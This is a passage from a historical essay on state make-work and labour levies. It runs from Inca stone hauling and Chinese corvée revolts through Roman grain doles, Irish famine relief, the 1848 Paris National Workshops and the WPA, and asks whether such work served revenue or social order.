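Cieza also reported that Huayna Capac, who governed the empire until his death in the 1520s, often said that it helped to keep people under subjection, when they had no other work, "to make them remove a hill from one place to another". Some English translations have "mountain" instead of "hill". Cieza adds that Huayna Capac even had stones brought from Cuzco for buildings in Quito, which were still standing when Cieza wrote.

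If the remark is genuine, it meets four parts of the five-part test: the people had nothing to do, the ruler feared losing control of them, he invented the work for that reason, and nobody needed the hill moved. It does not show the fifth part, an effect on unrest.

But the sentence just before it in Cieza's chronicle describes a punishment. Some towns near Cuzco had risen up, so Huayna Capac beheaded the leaders and ordered the townspeople to drag a set quantity of Cuzco stone to Tomebamba, his northern capital in what is now Ecuador. He ordered the hauling to punish the uprising, not to keep idle men out of trouble.

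Two other passages in the chronicle seem closer to make-work. Huayna Capac ordered settlers he had moved in the south to work without holidays, because he thought men with holidays cared only about causing scandals and seducing women. This is Pliny's theory of idleness, applied more to morals than to revolt. Cieza also reports that when the people of one province said they had nothing to pay as tribute, the Inca required each of them to hand in a cane full of live lice every four months. The lice must have been useless to the state, but collecting them would not have filled many days. The demand established that the people owed tax before they had anything worth taxing, and it lapsed once they had flocks and could pay in cloth. According to Cieza, the Inca wanted every subject to contribute something.

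The Incas also moved hills for practical reasons. To build Huayna Capac's country estate in the Yucay valley near Cuzco, a reported 150,000 provincial workers moved the river and levelled hills along its course so that the valley floor could be planted. Covey and Dalton take this account from Juan de Betanzos, another Spanish chronicler of the 1550s. Huayna Capac might well have boasted afterwards that he could make his people move a hill, and someone retelling the boast could have turned it into a maxim about idleness. This is only a guess, but it shows why a single reported saying is weak evidence.

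Cieza wrote down the saying some 25 years after Huayna Capac died. He relied on the memories of nobles whose families had run the empire, and he admitted that their accounts often differed. The nobles had reason to remember the government as firm, and Cieza had reason to admire it because he thought Spanish greed was emptying the country. He may have known the ancient story about the pyramids, since he compared Inca roads with Roman ones and Inca kings with Alexander.

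Such stories were also useful to the Spanish. Covey and Dalton argue that early accounts of Inca land and labour were written to help intensify colonial labour demands. Philip II sent out questionnaires about what the Incas had taken from their subjects, so that he could present his own demands as moderate. *El trabajo indigena en los Andes*, a Wilson Center paper on colonial labour, describes Spaniards in Peru who called Indians lazy by nature and wanted to force them to work for hire. For these Spaniards, the story of a wise Inca who never let anyone rest was a convenient precedent. This doesn't prove that Cieza made the remark up, and his criticism of Spanish rule suggests that he wasn't writing to please employers.

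The Incas feared rebellion, but they relied more on resettlement than on labour to prevent it. Under Huayna Capac's grandfather, lords around Lake Titicaca had killed Inca officials and gone to war, though Cieza insists the governors there had not been harsh. The Jesuit Bernabé Cobo, writing in 1653, says the Incas removed six or seven thousand families from each newly conquered province and replaced them with families from elsewhere. In the translation in Oregon State University's *The Inca Empire*, Cobo says the ruler thought he could not keep distant peoples obedient any other way. If the settlers rebelled, the locals put them down, and vice versa. Resettlement separated potential rebels, whereas hauling a stone in a gang would have brought them together.

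### The stones at Saraguro

The story about hauling stone is at least partly true. More than 450 finely worked Inca building blocks lie near Saraguro, in the southern highlands of Ecuador. Ogburn (2004), in *Evidence for Long-Distance Transportation of Building Stones in the Inka Empire*, used X-ray fluorescence to compare the levels of nine elements in samples from the blocks and from three Inca quarries, one in southern Ecuador and two near Cuzco. The blocks closely matched Rumiqolqa, one of the Cuzco quarries, so people had moved them more than 1,600 kilometres. No one knows of large objects being moved farther in the Americas before Columbus.

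Ogburn concludes that this was "made-work", which used up surplus labour on tasks with no practical purpose and strengthened the state's control over its provinces. The chemical evidence supports the claim that the work had no practical purpose better than the claim that it strengthened control. The Incas had a quarry of the same kind of rock, andesite, in southern Ecuador, so they could have got building stone there with far less labour. But the chemical match cannot show why they wanted stone from Cuzco in particular.

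Ogburn himself gives another reason in his companion article, *Power in Stone* (2004). He argues that the blocks carried the sanctity and power of Cuzco to Tomebamba, and that hauling them showed everyone along the road how much labour the state commanded. If Huayna Capac believed the stones were sacred, hauling them was no more make-work than building a pharaoh's tomb, because the journey was part of their value.

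The project was probably also too small to absorb an empire's spare labour, on a rough calculation. If each block needed 20 men and moved ten kilometres a day, figures chosen only for illustration, one block would take 160 days and 3,200 man-days, and all 450 would take 1.44 million man-days. That is 60 days' service from each of 24,000 men. An empire of ten million people, with five to a household, had two million households, so the whole haul would have required one turn of service from about 1.2% of them. The same work would have been a crushing penalty for a handful of rebellious towns. The blocks are therefore better evidence of punishment and display than of a policy of occupying the idle.

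### Levies and revolts in China

Large labour levies in China came before some of its most famous rebellions. In three especially well-known episodes, gathering men for the state gave rebels an opportunity.

In 209 BC, the year after the First Emperor of the Qin dynasty died, heavy rain stopped 900 conscripts on their way to guard the northern frontier. The historian Sima Qian, writing about a century later, says that two of them, Chen Sheng and Wu Guang, believed the penalty for arriving late was death and decided they might as well rebel. They killed their officers, and within three years the dynasty had fallen. Qin statutes that archaeologists found in a tomb at Shuihudi in 1975 cast some doubt on this story. They prescribe a reprimand or a fine for late arrival at ordinary labour service, and they allow officials to cancel a levy because of rain. Frontier duty may have come under harsher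 rules, or Chen Sheng may have exaggerated the danger to win the others over.

Sima Qian gives better examples of construction work producing rebels. Ying Bu, a convict labourer at the First Emperor's tomb, got to know the leaders and bold spirits among the huge workforce, then escaped with some of them and became a bandit and later a rebel general. Liu Bang, a minor official, was escorting convicts to the same site when so many ran away that he let the rest go. Some stayed with him, and he went on to found the Han dynasty. In 208 BC three of the Qin court's most senior ministers told the Second Emperor that banditry was spreading because frontier service, transport duty and construction were so hard and taxes so high. They advised him to stop building his palace, and he had them arrested. They would have given the opposite advice if they had believed that work kept people quiet.

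The second case is the Sui dynasty, under which each adult man owed 20 days of labour a year. Emperor Yang, who came to the throne in 604, took much more. According to the official history, he called up more than a million people for a canal in 605 and again for another in 608, when officials ran short of men and began to take women. He then assembled an army of over a million to invade Korea, with even more people to carry its supplies. Revolts began in 611 in Shandong, which had suffered floods and lay close to the preparations for war. One rebel leader attracted followers with a song about not going to die for nothing in Liaodong, on the way to Korea. In 613 Yang Xuangan, the official in charge of grain transport, rebelled and recruited thousands of his own porters and boatmen. The dynasty collapsed in 618.

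The third is the Yellow River project of 1351, under the Mongol Yuan dynasty. The river had burst its banks and changed course, and the government assembled 150,000 labourers and 20,000 soldiers to return it to its old course. An official, Cheng Zun, had warned that people in the area were starving and that gathering 200,000 men there might cause worse trouble than the river. Members of a religious movement, later known as the Red Turbans, are said to have spread a rhyme that a one-eyed stone figure would set the empire in revolt, then buried such a figure where the labourers would dig it up. Their rebellion broke out within weeks of the start of work.

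These levies could lead to revolt in several ways. People resented the danger, the beatings and the unpaid time. If a man was away at sowing time, his family could lose a year's food, so a long levy could cause the hunger that drove others to banditry. The state also gathered thousands of angry young men from different villages, fed them in one place and divided them into groups with leaders, which made it easier for rebels to organise them. Yang Xuangan, for example, could form an army from the men already carrying grain for him.

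Historians differ on how much the levies mattered. Those who study the Sui usually put the failed Korean wars ahead of the canals, and the timing supports them, since years of canal-digging passed without a major rising. The surviving histories were also written by officials of the Tang, the dynasty that replaced the Sui and had good reason to discredit Emperor Yang. The scholars who compiled the official history of the Yuan soon after its fall complained that people blamed the disorder of 1351 entirely on the river works. They argued that the dynasty had been in decline long before and that disorder would have come anyway. The modern historian John Dardess went further, arguing that the government had nearly crushed the rebels by the end of 1354, when the emperor dismissed his chief minister in the middle of a siege.

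The three cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous for the rebellions that followed. Chinese governments levied labour almost every year for two thousand years, and most levies did not bring down a dynasty. The cases show that mass labour can make unrest worse, but not how often it does.

Paid work during a famine could instead help keep order. When hunger struck the lower Yangtze in 1050, Fan Zhongyan, the prefect of Hangzhou, encouraged temples to build while wages were low and had the government repair granaries and offices. The scholar Shen Kuo later wrote that Hangzhou was the only place in the region that stayed calm that year. Fan's projects paid wages to people who needed them, unlike Emperor Yang's, which took workers away from their livelihoods.

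### Labour as revenue in French Africa

Enough records survive from colonial Africa to estimate the monetary value of corvée, which is not possible for Peru or ancient China. From 1912 France required healthy adult men in its West African colonies to work unpaid on public projects for a set number of days each year, and it soon introduced similar rules in Equatorial Africa. The men mostly built and maintained roads and telegraph lines. Officially, they had to receive rations if they worked more than five kilometres from home, and the work had to avoid the busy farming seasons.

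Van Waijenburg (2015), in *Financing the African Colonial State*, estimated what the colonies would have had to pay in wages for this labour. She assumed that 20% of the population owed it, then multiplied the number of people by the official days per man and the daily wage for unskilled work. For example, if a colony of one million people demanded ten days from each of these men, and the daily wage was one franc, the labour was worth two million francs. If the colony also collected four million francs in cash, the labour was worth 50% of its cash revenue.

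Her results for six of the 15 colonies show how widely the figure varied.

| Colony | 1913 or 1915 | 1920 | 1925 | 1929 | 1934 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oubangui-Chari (now the Central African Republic) | 142% | 58% | 30% | 16% | 41% |
| Chad | 97% | 31% | 29% | 29% | 51% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 50% | 24% | 15% | 11% | 21% |
| Soudan (now Mali) | 42% | 24% | 26% | 15% | 21% |
| Dahomey (now Benin) | 21% | 14% | 15% | 18% | 47% |
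| Madagascar | 12% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 14% |

The median was 42% across the 11 colonies with data for the earliest date. By 1929, when cash revenue had grown, the median across all 15 colonies was 16%.

The working paper's text says that corvée was worth more than all reported revenue in most colonies, and Raul Duarte's summary for Harvard says that it often exceeded all cash taxes combined. The table doesn't support these claims, because only Oubangui-Chari passed 100%, although Chad came close. The version published in 2018 claims only that labour was the largest single component of early budgets in most places. This fits the figures better, since a colony's cash came from several taxes.

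Van Waijenburg considers her numbers a lower bound. In 14 cases she could check her totals against official counts of the days demanded, and those counts implied that about 23% of people had to serve, not 20%. Officials also took far more time than they declared. The official average in French West Africa in the mid-1930s was about eight days a year, but one observer reported 30 to 40. Her figures also leave out conscripts on longer contracts, such as the roughly 127,000 people recruited to build the Congo-Ocean railway, more than 14,000 of whom died. However, some men deserted or worked slowly, which would reduce the true total. Her method also values the labour at what it would have cost to replace, which can be more than it was worth, since a governor might use unpaid workers to build a road he would never have paid for.

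Labour was scarce in French colonial Africa because most families had enough land to live on and saw little reason to take dangerous jobs at low pay. French officials often justified forced labour by saying that Africans were naturally idle. But thousands of workers crossed from French territory into the British Gold Coast every year to work for cocoa farmers, who paid better. Some of them also went to escape forced labour at home.

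### Revenue and order

The French rules suggest that officials wanted the labour or its value in money. Officials let some people pay a daily fee instead of working, at first mainly Europeans and a small African elite, and extended the option to others in the 1920s. The fee was often below the going wage. In Togo, officials explained in the 1926 budget that a man could see the advantage of earning a normal wage and using it to pay the fee. A government that wanted to keep men occupied might also have accepted this, since they had to earn the fee somehow, but French officials took money from people who had sold crops just as readily. Elsewhere, officials made men who could not pay their cash taxes work off the debt.

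Van Waijenburg notes that some of the busier commercial districts owed more days of labour at the height of their development than poorer areas inland. She suggests that governments accepted a risk of local unrest to build roads that would bring in trade, but her data are too thin to test this properly. If she is right, officials were willing to give up some peace for revenue, the opposite of what we would expect if the labour was meant to pacify people.

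The Inca evidence is more mixed, because Huayna Capac may have thought that idle subjects were dangerous. Even so, most of their work under the mit'a was obviously useful, and the state counted households and assigned quotas whether or not anyone was restless. Corvée in general fits a motive of raising revenue much better than one of preventing unrest. When it helped rulers keep order, it probably did so through what the workers built. An Inca army could march quickly to a rebellious province because earlier levies had laid the road and filled the storehouses beside it.

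## Rome, Ireland and Paris: relief work or handouts

Corvée took time from people who mostly had their own work to do. But when people have too little work and not enough to eat, a government can create jobs for them or give them food or money. Officials in ancient Rome, in Ireland during the famine of the 1840s and in Paris in 1848 knew they could do either, and some of the reasons for their choices survive.

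### Grain for Roman citizens

In 123 BC Gaius Gracchus, a reforming tribune, passed a law under which the Roman state sold grain to citizens every month at a fixed price. Garnsey and Rathbone (1985), in *The Background to the Grain Law of Gaius Gracchus*, suspect a buyer paid two silver coins for five modii, or about 33 kilograms of wheat. Ancient writers complained that the law made people lazy and drained the treasury. Garnsey and Rathbone think Gracchus was also trying to make the food supply more reliable. Rome had run short of grain several times in the previous twenty years, and wars had disrupted Sicily and Sardinia, two of its main sources.

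Any citizen, rich or poor, could buy the grain. The senator Piso, who had led the opposition to the law, came for his share because he regarded the grain as his property. The very poor, who might not have the two coins, still depended on the charity of the rich.

Politicians fought over the grain for decades, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Feeding the City*. The dictator Sulla abolished the distributions around 81 BC, and two consuls restored them for a limited number of people in 73. Cato the Younger, a conservative senator, had the list of recipients extended in 62, and the tribune Clodius made the grain free in 58.

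Plutarch writes in his *Life of Caesar* that Cato feared "a revolutionary movement" among the poor, who had placed their hopes in Julius Caesar. Cato persuaded the Senate to include the landless poor in the distributions, at a cost of 1,250 talents a year, and Plutarch claims in his *Life of Cato the Younger* that this ended the danger. But Plutarch wrote about 160 years later and admired Cato, and Caesar went on to take power anyway, so Plutarch's verdict on the result is worth little. The motive is easier to believe, since Cato normally guarded the treasury closely, and it makes him a good example of a politician who responded to fear of the poor with a transfer.

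By the 40s BC, 320,000 people were receiving free grain. Caesar cut the number to 150,000, according to Suetonius's *The Life of Julius Caesar*. He had the recipients counted street by street with the help of landlords, then capped the list, so new people could join only when someone on it died. Each recipient got five modii a month, so the cut saved about ten million modii a year, or nearly 70,000 tonnes of grain. There is no record of a revolt by the 170,000 people who lost their grain. But Caesar had just won a civil war, and he also settled 80,000 citizens in colonies overseas, so few governments could count on cutting a handout as easily.

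The number then rose again, and Augustus, the first emperor, fixed it at just over 200,000 in 2 BC. Suetonius, in *The Life of Augustus*, quotes him as saying that he would have preferred to end the distributions because they led people to neglect farming, but had kept them because he was sure someone would bring them back to win popular favour. This was a reasonable prediction, since Sulla's abolition had lasted less than ten years. Unlike Cato, Augustus was worried about rivals making promises.

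Augustus also tried to give out tickets for four months' grain at a time, so that people would not have to leave their work so often, but he went back to monthly distributions when they asked him to. Holleran, in *Getting a job*, a study of how people found work in Rome, points out that Augustus's plan makes sense only if the recipients had jobs. Five modii was more than one man needed, but it could not feed a family, and it did not pay the rent. The grain therefore supplemented wages, and few people could have lived on it without working.

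### Vespasian and the columns

The best-known Roman story about make-work concerns Vespasian, emperor from AD 69 to 79. In *The Life of Vespasian*, written around AD 120, Suetonius writes that an engineer offered to move some heavy columns to the Capitol cheaply. Vespasian rewarded him handsomely for his invention but refused to use it, saying, "You must let me feed my poor commons."

Moving the columns was useful work, because Vespasian wanted them on the Capitol, where fire had destroyed Rome's chief temple just before he took power. But the extra labour was make-work. Suppose 20 men with the machine could have done the work of 100 without it. Hiring all 100 would then have meant paying 80 of them only so that they could eat.

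Suetonius tells the story in a chapter about Vespasian's generosity, alongside salaries for teachers and presents for poets, and gives no sign that the emperor feared the people he was feeding. But Rome had recently experienced unemployment. Holleran cites the historian Tacitus on a flood in AD 69 that left people hungry both because they had no work and because food was short.

Suetonius's story about Vespasian and the device may not be true. Brunt (1980), in *Free Labour and Public Works at Rome*, reports that the historian G. E. M. de Ste Croix considered it fictional because Vespasian could have used the device to build military fortifications. De Ste Croix conceded that Suetonius believed the story, which shows that Romans expected ordinary citizens to earn money on public works.

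In 1978 the classicist Lionel Casson argued that gangs of slaves, owned or hired by the state, did the work on public buildings. If so, turning down the machine would have fed few free citizens. Casson reinterpreted the story to fit his view, but Brunt called that reading impossible. Brunt believed that free day labourers did much of the building. He admitted that texts, inscriptions and archaeology could not prove this, and he withdrew a passage from Cicero he had once used to illustrate it.

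The case for free labour is mainly economic. The need for unskilled labour on building sites rose and fell, so hiring free men by the day was cheaper than feeding slaves all year. The common people also had to earn money because the grain did not cover their needs. Gerding (2019), in *Public building and clientage*, finds that most historians now favour Brunt's view. Slaves and former slaves dominate the inscriptions that mention Roman workers, but Holleran thinks this is because former slaves were especially keen to put them up.

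If Brunt is right, a large building project put a lot of money into poor people's hands. Almost 80% of the spending on the Baths of Caracalla, built in the early third century, went on the workforce. Gerding compares such jobs to the emperors' cash handouts and sees them as a form of patronage. Gaius Gracchus personally directed the building of the roads and granaries his laws paid for, and an ancient historian wrote that this left the contractors and craftsmen ready to do whatever he wanted. Gerding adds that Gracchus used building workers in street fighting, though in the episode he cites they only pulled down paid seating around the Forum so that the poor could watch a gladiator show for free. Even so, the episode shows why other senators disliked one man having so many workmen.

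Rome had several reasons to keep a permanent handout alongside its building projects. The grain was a privilege of citizenship, so a shopkeeper who did not want to haul stone could still claim it. Building work was irregular and depended on the emperor's plans, but people needed food every month. The distributions also gave the state a steady reason to store and ship grain, which helped protect the city from shortages. And, as Augustus saw, any ruler who abolished them would give his rivals an opportunity. These reasons applied whether or not the emperors thought that work kept people quieter than grain did.

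### Roads for the starving in Ireland

Disease ruined part of Ireland's potato crop in 1845 and nearly all of it in 1846. Millions of people had eaten little else. The British government, which ruled Ireland, decided to rely mainly on work relief. Local ratepayers met to propose projects, the Board of Works in Dublin approved and ran them, and relief committees listed the people who needed jobs. *Ireland's Great Famine*, an encyclopaedia article, explains that local taxpayers and the central government were to share the cost.

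The works were not supposed to profit private landowners. Many British politicians blamed the landlords for Ireland's poverty and did not want public money to improve their estates. Draining farmland would have been the most useful work, but nearly all farmland was privately owned, so labourers built roads instead, and the country soon had more than it needed. Library Ireland's *The Famine Year of 1847*, a chapter by the nationalist John Mitchel, describes a "Reproductive Committee" of lords and gentlemen who asked that some of the labour go to tasks "that might be of use". Mitchel was a bitter enemy of British rule, and the landowners on the committee had an obvious interest in getting their fields drained. Still, the government had already partly given way in October 1846, when it began to allow drainage on private estates if the owners took on the debt, though few did.

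Many of these roads were make-work in the strict sense, because the Board would never have built them if people had not been starving. The rule made this more likely, since a project useful to someone was harder to approve. Officials wanted the work mainly as a test of need. They reasoned that only people with no alternative would break stones for low pay, whereas anybody might accept free food. Even in early 1847, Charles Trevelyan, the senior Treasury official in charge of relief, feared dependence more than rebellion. In The Irish Times' *Work to be replaced by soup kitchens*, he accepts that thousands were likely to die in "a real famine", yet warns of what would follow if the Irish found they could get something free.

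By late November 1846 Ireland's public works paid between sixpence and eightpence a day, according to The Irish Times' *Public works fail to aid starving*, while the price of maize meal was rising to twopence a pound. At that price, six days' pay at the higher rate bought 24 pounds of meal. For a family of five, that was 11 ounces each a day, or roughly 1,100 calories. The lower rate bought about 8 ounces each, or 840 calories. A man breaking stones needed several times as much, and spending all his pay on meal left nothing for rent, fuel or clothes.

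Many workers got less than this. There were too few clerks to pay them, engineers to lay out the works and stewards to measure what they had done. The Board needed the measurements because it preferred to pay by the task, which penalised anyone who was weak or badly equipped. Mitchel describes people digging up good roads with spades and turf-cutters and earning too little to stay alive. The relief committee in Mallow, County Cork, reported that "the men on the works are starving".

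At their peak in the spring of 1847, Ireland's public works employed 700,000 people, or one in twelve of the population. If each worker supported four others, the works supported about 3.5 million people. *Ireland's Great Famine* gives three reasons why they failed to contain the famine: many jobs did not go to the neediest, the average wage was too low, and the work exposed malnourished people in thin clothes to the worst months of the year. For the weakest, working on the roads may have been more dangerous than receiving the same income without working.

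### From wages to soup

In February 1847 Parliament passed the Temporary Relief Act, which replaced the public works with free food from soup kitchens. The Board of Works began dismissing people in March, before many of the kitchens were ready. *The Treasury's fatal choice*, in Times Higher Education, notes that historians have severely criticised this gap. Workhouses struggled with new admissions in the meantime, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ.

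At their peak the kitchens fed about three million people a day. *Ireland's Great Famine* dates the peak to early 1847, but RTÉ's date of summer is more plausible, given how long the kitchens took to open. An adult's standard ration was a pound of meal or bread, or a quart of thickened soup with a smaller piece of bread, and young children got half. Two adults and three small children would have received the equivalent of 3.5 pounds of meal a day, almost exactly what a man earning eightpence could have bought for them the previous November. The kitchens' advantage was that they provided food every day, including to people who could not work, and did not require anyone to work outdoors in winter to get it.

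The soup kitchens were also cheaper, costing about £1.7 million against nearly £5 million for the public works of 1846–47. Some of the difference is due to timing, since the works lasted longer and the price of maize fell by more than half between February and August 1847. But the kitchens also did not have to pay for engineers, tools or unwanted roads.

Mortality seemed to fall while the kitchens operated, though *Ireland's Great Famine* notes that doubts remain. Warmer weather and cheaper food would have saved lives in the summer of 1847 under either system, and many of the most vulnerable people had already died, so it is hard to say how many lives the kitchens saved. Still, feeding people directly clearly suited a population too weak for heavy labour. The government nevertheless closed the kitchens that autumn and left relief to the Irish poor law, which Irish ratepayers had to fund.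 Around a million people died over the whole famine.

The works did not eliminate disorder. In December 1846, after someone shot an overseer at Clare Abbey in County Clare, officials closed the works there, which punished hundreds of families who had nothing to do with the attack. Later, crowds in a few places wrecked soup kitchens because they wanted wages or uncooked meal. But ending 700,000 jobs did not set off a general uprising. This is some evidence that a government can end work relief without revolt if it offers food instead, though starving people are also less able to rebel.

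### The National Workshops in Paris

In February 1848 a revolution in Paris overthrew King Louis-Philippe and worsened an existing trade depression. Armed workers demanded a right to work, and the new republican government promised it within days, then set up the National Workshops. The name recalled the socialist Louis Blanc's plan for cooperatives in which workers would practise their own trades. Alexandre Marie, the minister of public works, opposed Blanc and simply wanted to get unemployed men off the streets and on to the public payroll.

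At first, local town halls handled the applicants, but the crowds overwhelmed them. On 5 March Émile Thomas, a young chemist, took charge. At that time 14,000 people were unemployed and another 4,000 or 5,000 were already on public works, according to *National Workshops*, an old Encyclopaedia Britannica entry. By mid-April some 65,000 people had enrolled, and by June almost 120,000, in a city of about a million. Workers came in from the provinces to join, and employers kept closing.

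Ohio University's *Thomas, Emile* describes Thomas's plan as semi-military. Ten men and a leader formed a squad, five squads and a brigadier formed a brigade, and 16 brigades with their officers formed a company of about 900. The men elected the lower leaders, and students from his old engineering school held many of the higher posts. Officers could call the roll, hand out pay and pass on orders quickly.

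The government struggled to find work for the men. They levelled ground, mended roads and replanted trees that the revolutionaries had cut down for barricades. Ohio University's *June Days (June 22-26, 1848)* notes that the only work was menial, that none of it suited skilled craftsmen, and that there was not enough to go round. At first a man got two francs for a day with work and one and a half for a day without. In mid-March the government cut the idle rate to one franc and guaranteed work at least every other day. Weekly pay for someone who worked three days out of six fell from ten and a half francs to nine. As enrolment grew, even three days of work became hard to provide.

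Thomas later wrote that Marie had privately told him to win the men's loyalty and not to spare money, because the government might one day need them in the streets. Thomas published this after the government had removed him, when he had reason to stress how useful he had been, but his account fits the organisation he built. Marie wanted the workshops to keep the unemployed away from the radicals around Blanc and to make them his own supporters. Like Gracchus's opponents, he understood that a large workforce could become a political following.

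For about two months the plan seemed to work. Thomas met regularly with delegates from the brigades, who could air complaints and hear the government's side, and most members stayed out of radical demonstrations. The men had pay, officers they knew and some reason to believe the republic would keep its promise. It is hard to explain their restraint by their being kept busy, since on any given day many of them had nothing to do.

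### Why the workshops closed, and who fought

Elections in April produced an Assembly with a conservative majority. Most voters lived in the countryside, where the government had just raised direct taxes by 45%, and many of them believed they were paying Parisians to play cards. With 120,000 members at eight or nine francs a week, the workshops would have cost around a million francs a week in pay alone. Employers complained that the workshops drew men away from ordinary jobs. On 15 May a crowd that included some workshop members invaded the Assembly, and conservatives began to see the brigades as a potential army.

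Later that month the government dismissed Thomas and had the police take him to Bordeaux. On 21 June it ordered members aged 18 to 25 to join the army or lose their pay, and prepared to send others to work in the provinces. The next day Louis Pujol, a workshop officer, led a deputation to Marie, who said the government would use force if the men refused to go. On 23 June a committee under the Comte de Falloux called for the workshops to close within three days, according to Wikipedia's *June Days uprising*. By that evening barricades had gone up across eastern Paris. The army and its allies crushed the rising by 26 June. Several thousand people died, and the authorities arrested more than 11,000.

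*The meaning of class struggle*, an article on Marx's account of the June Days as a battle between the proletariat and the bourgeoisie, reports that the insurgents were mostly artisans. Many of the men who shot at them in the Mobile Guard were artisans too. The government had recruited this force from young unemployed Parisians after the revolution. The Guards came from the same social background as the insurgents and earned one and a half francs a day, about as much as a workshop member. Poverty and trade therefore cannot explain why some men fought for the government and others against it.

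The sociologist Mark Traugott attributes the workshop members' rebellion and the Mobile Guard's loyalty to how the government treated each organisation. *Choosing June* (Age of Revolutions, 2021) summarises his argument that officials had built up real influence over the workshop members, then lost it through their hostility after they dismissed Thomas. Members moved quickly from civil disobedience to rebellion, and the government's fear that the workshops would turn against it became "a self-fulfilling prophecy". The Mobile Guard kept its pay, barracks and officers, and stayed loyal. The comparison is persuasive, but treatment may not explain the whole difference, because the Guards were also younger, fewer of them had families to support, and they lived apart from their old neighbours.

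Most workshop members probably did not fight, although some brigades fought together under their own leaders. Estimates of the number of insurgents range from about 10,000 to 50,000, and not all of them belonged to the workshops. If every insurgent had been a member, seven in eight members would have stayed out of the fighting if there were 15,000 insurgents, and more than half if there were 50,000.

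The June Days support two accounts of what work relief does. In one, the workshops kept the peace until the government withdrew them. The timing fits, since Paris was full of unemployed men but stayed fairly calm for two months, then rose within days of the ultimatum. In the other, the workshops organised the rebels by bringing together men from scattered trades, teaching them to act in squads and giving them leaders such as Pujol. The labour levies in China had similarly brought together conscripts who later rebelled.

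Both accounts can be true, because the same brigades that passed down orders from Thomas could pass on a call to revolt once he had gone. The second account needs some qualification, because Parisians had built barricades in February without any workshops to organise them. The brigades probably made the June rising larger and more disciplined, but they were not necessary for one. The first account is hard to prove, because the government took away the men's pay, their director and the promised right to work within a month, and nobody can tell which loss mattered most.

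Some Marxist historians have argued that the government provoked the rising so that it could crush the workers. According to Age of Revolutions, their evidence for the mood beforehand comes especially from the memoirs of Maxime du Camp, a wealthy Parisian who fought in the National Guard. His memories of people complaining are poor evidence of a plan, and Traugott did not try to settle the question. Even without a plan, the Assembly chose harsh terms. It could have kept paying the members while ending the pointless digging, since it was already paying many of them for days they did not work. That would have been expensive, and rural taxpayers would have hated it, but it would have shown whether the men were attached to the work or to the money.

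## Work programmes of the 1930s: the WPA and Germany's motorways

In 1935 the United States had to choose whether to pay unemployed people for work or simply to pay them, a choice the French Assembly had handled badly in 1848. About a fifth of American workers had no ordinary job. President Franklin Roosevelt chose work for everyone fit to do it, and that spring set up the Works Progress Administration (WPA) under Harry Hopkins, a former social worker. About 8.5 million people worked for it at some point before it closed in 1943, though never more than 3.2 million at once, according to *The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market* (Neumann, Fishback and Kantor, 2010).

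The WPA took over from earlier agencies of the New Deal, Roosevelt's response to the Depression. Since 1933 the Federal Emergency Relief Administration (FERA) had given the states money for handouts and relief jobs. The Civil Works Administration had hired about four million people in the winter of 1933–34, at close to ordinary wages, then closed after a few months. Two other agencies continued alongside the WPA. The Public Works Administration paid private contractors to build dams and other large works, and the Civilian Conservation Corps put young men in camps to plant trees and fight soil erosion.

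### Who got a job and what it paid

A family in need applied to its local relief office, where officials compared its income with a standard budget for a household of that size. If the income fell short and someone in the family could work, the office could refer that person to the WPA, which normally took only one member of each family. *Politics, Relief, and Reform* (Wallis, Fishback and Kantor, 2006) notes that Congress repeatedly refused to let the WPA pay these offices for referrals, so Hopkins had little say over whom they chose. People unfit for work had to rely on state and local relief, some of which received federal help.

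WPA workers received a "security wage", a monthly sum that depended on their skill, the population of their area and local rates of pay. The first schedule ran from $19 for a labourer in the rural South to $94 for a professional in a big northern city. Their hourly pay was roughly half what private contractors paid on government construction.

The WPA kept hourly pay low so that private jobs would stay attractive. It also built mostly what governments had traditionally built, to avoid taking business from private firms. It told workers to accept private jobs when they could get them, and at times promised to take them back if the new job fell through.

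Many people stayed anyway, because a WPA job was more secure than a private one. In a longer working paper with the same title, Neumann, Fishback and Kantor (2007) report that 16% of the people on work relief in February 1936 stayed on it continuously for the next three years. In 1939 Congress ordered the WPA to drop anyone who had worked for it for more than 18 months. The WPA dismissed over 750,000 people that August and rehired 57% of them within a year.

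Work relief cost far more per family than direct relief, the American term for handouts. In the late 1930s a WPA worker earned a little over $50 a month on average, about twice what a family on general relief received, and the government also paid for supervision and some materials. But nearly nine-tenths of the WPA's own spending went on wages, so workers received most of the extra money. The government could have supported about twice as many families for the same money by sending them cheques at the usual relief rate. Sending cheques as large as WPA wages would have saved only the overheads, and the roads would not have been built.

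### Boondoggles, roads and school lunches

The word "boondoggle" became an insult in April 1935, a month before the WPA existed. A craft teacher told New York aldermen investigating relief that he taught people to make boondoggles, meaning handy things from scraps of leather or rope. Newspapers soon used the word for any relief project they considered a waste of money. Critics in Congress later accused the WPA of raking leaves in forests.

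The WPA's final report lists more than 650,000 miles of new or improved roads and streets, 78,000 new bridges, about 125,000 new or repaired public buildings and 8,000 parks. WPA workers also built LaGuardia Airport in New York. Women in WPA sewing rooms made hundreds of millions of garments, and WPA kitchens served over a billion school lunches. The agency compiled the list to defend its record, and a mile of regravelled farm road counts the same as a mile of new highway. Even so, most of the items are things that towns want.

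Apart from some federal projects, such as those for theatre and writing, each WPA project had a sponsor, usually a town, county or state, which proposed it and paid part of the cost. From 1940 sponsors had to cover at least a quarter of the total in each state. These payments are only a rough guide to how much sponsors wanted the projects. A town that put $25,000 towards a $100,000 sewer presumably wanted it, but the payment shows only that the town valued the sewer at $25,000 or more. Without the WPA, the town might have paid the full price a few years later or never built the sewer.

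Economists of the time distinguished useful public works from work intended to keep men busy. Gayer (1935), in *Planned Public Works As An Agency Of Economic Stabilization*, explains that proper public works had to be useful and employ qualified people at ordinary wages. He thought governments often fell back on wasteful relief work chiefly because they had too few plans ready when a slump arrived. By this standard, a WPA bridge was useful but did not count as proper public works, since the agency hired people because they were poor and paid them relief wages.

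Roosevelt had also asked for projects that used a lot of direct labour, so crews often did by hand what a machine could have done more cheaply. As with Vespasian's columns, the product could be useful even though some of the labour was make-work. Only a minority of the projects were useless, but a good deal of the digging by hand was unnecessary.

### Why Roosevelt and Hopkins preferred jobs

In January 1935, Roosevelt told Congress that handing out relief was like administering "a narcotic, a subtle destroyer of the human spirit". He wanted the federal government to stop doing this and instead give jobs to the 3.5 million people on relief who could work. He said the work should be useful and should pay more than the dole, but not so much that people would turn down private jobs.

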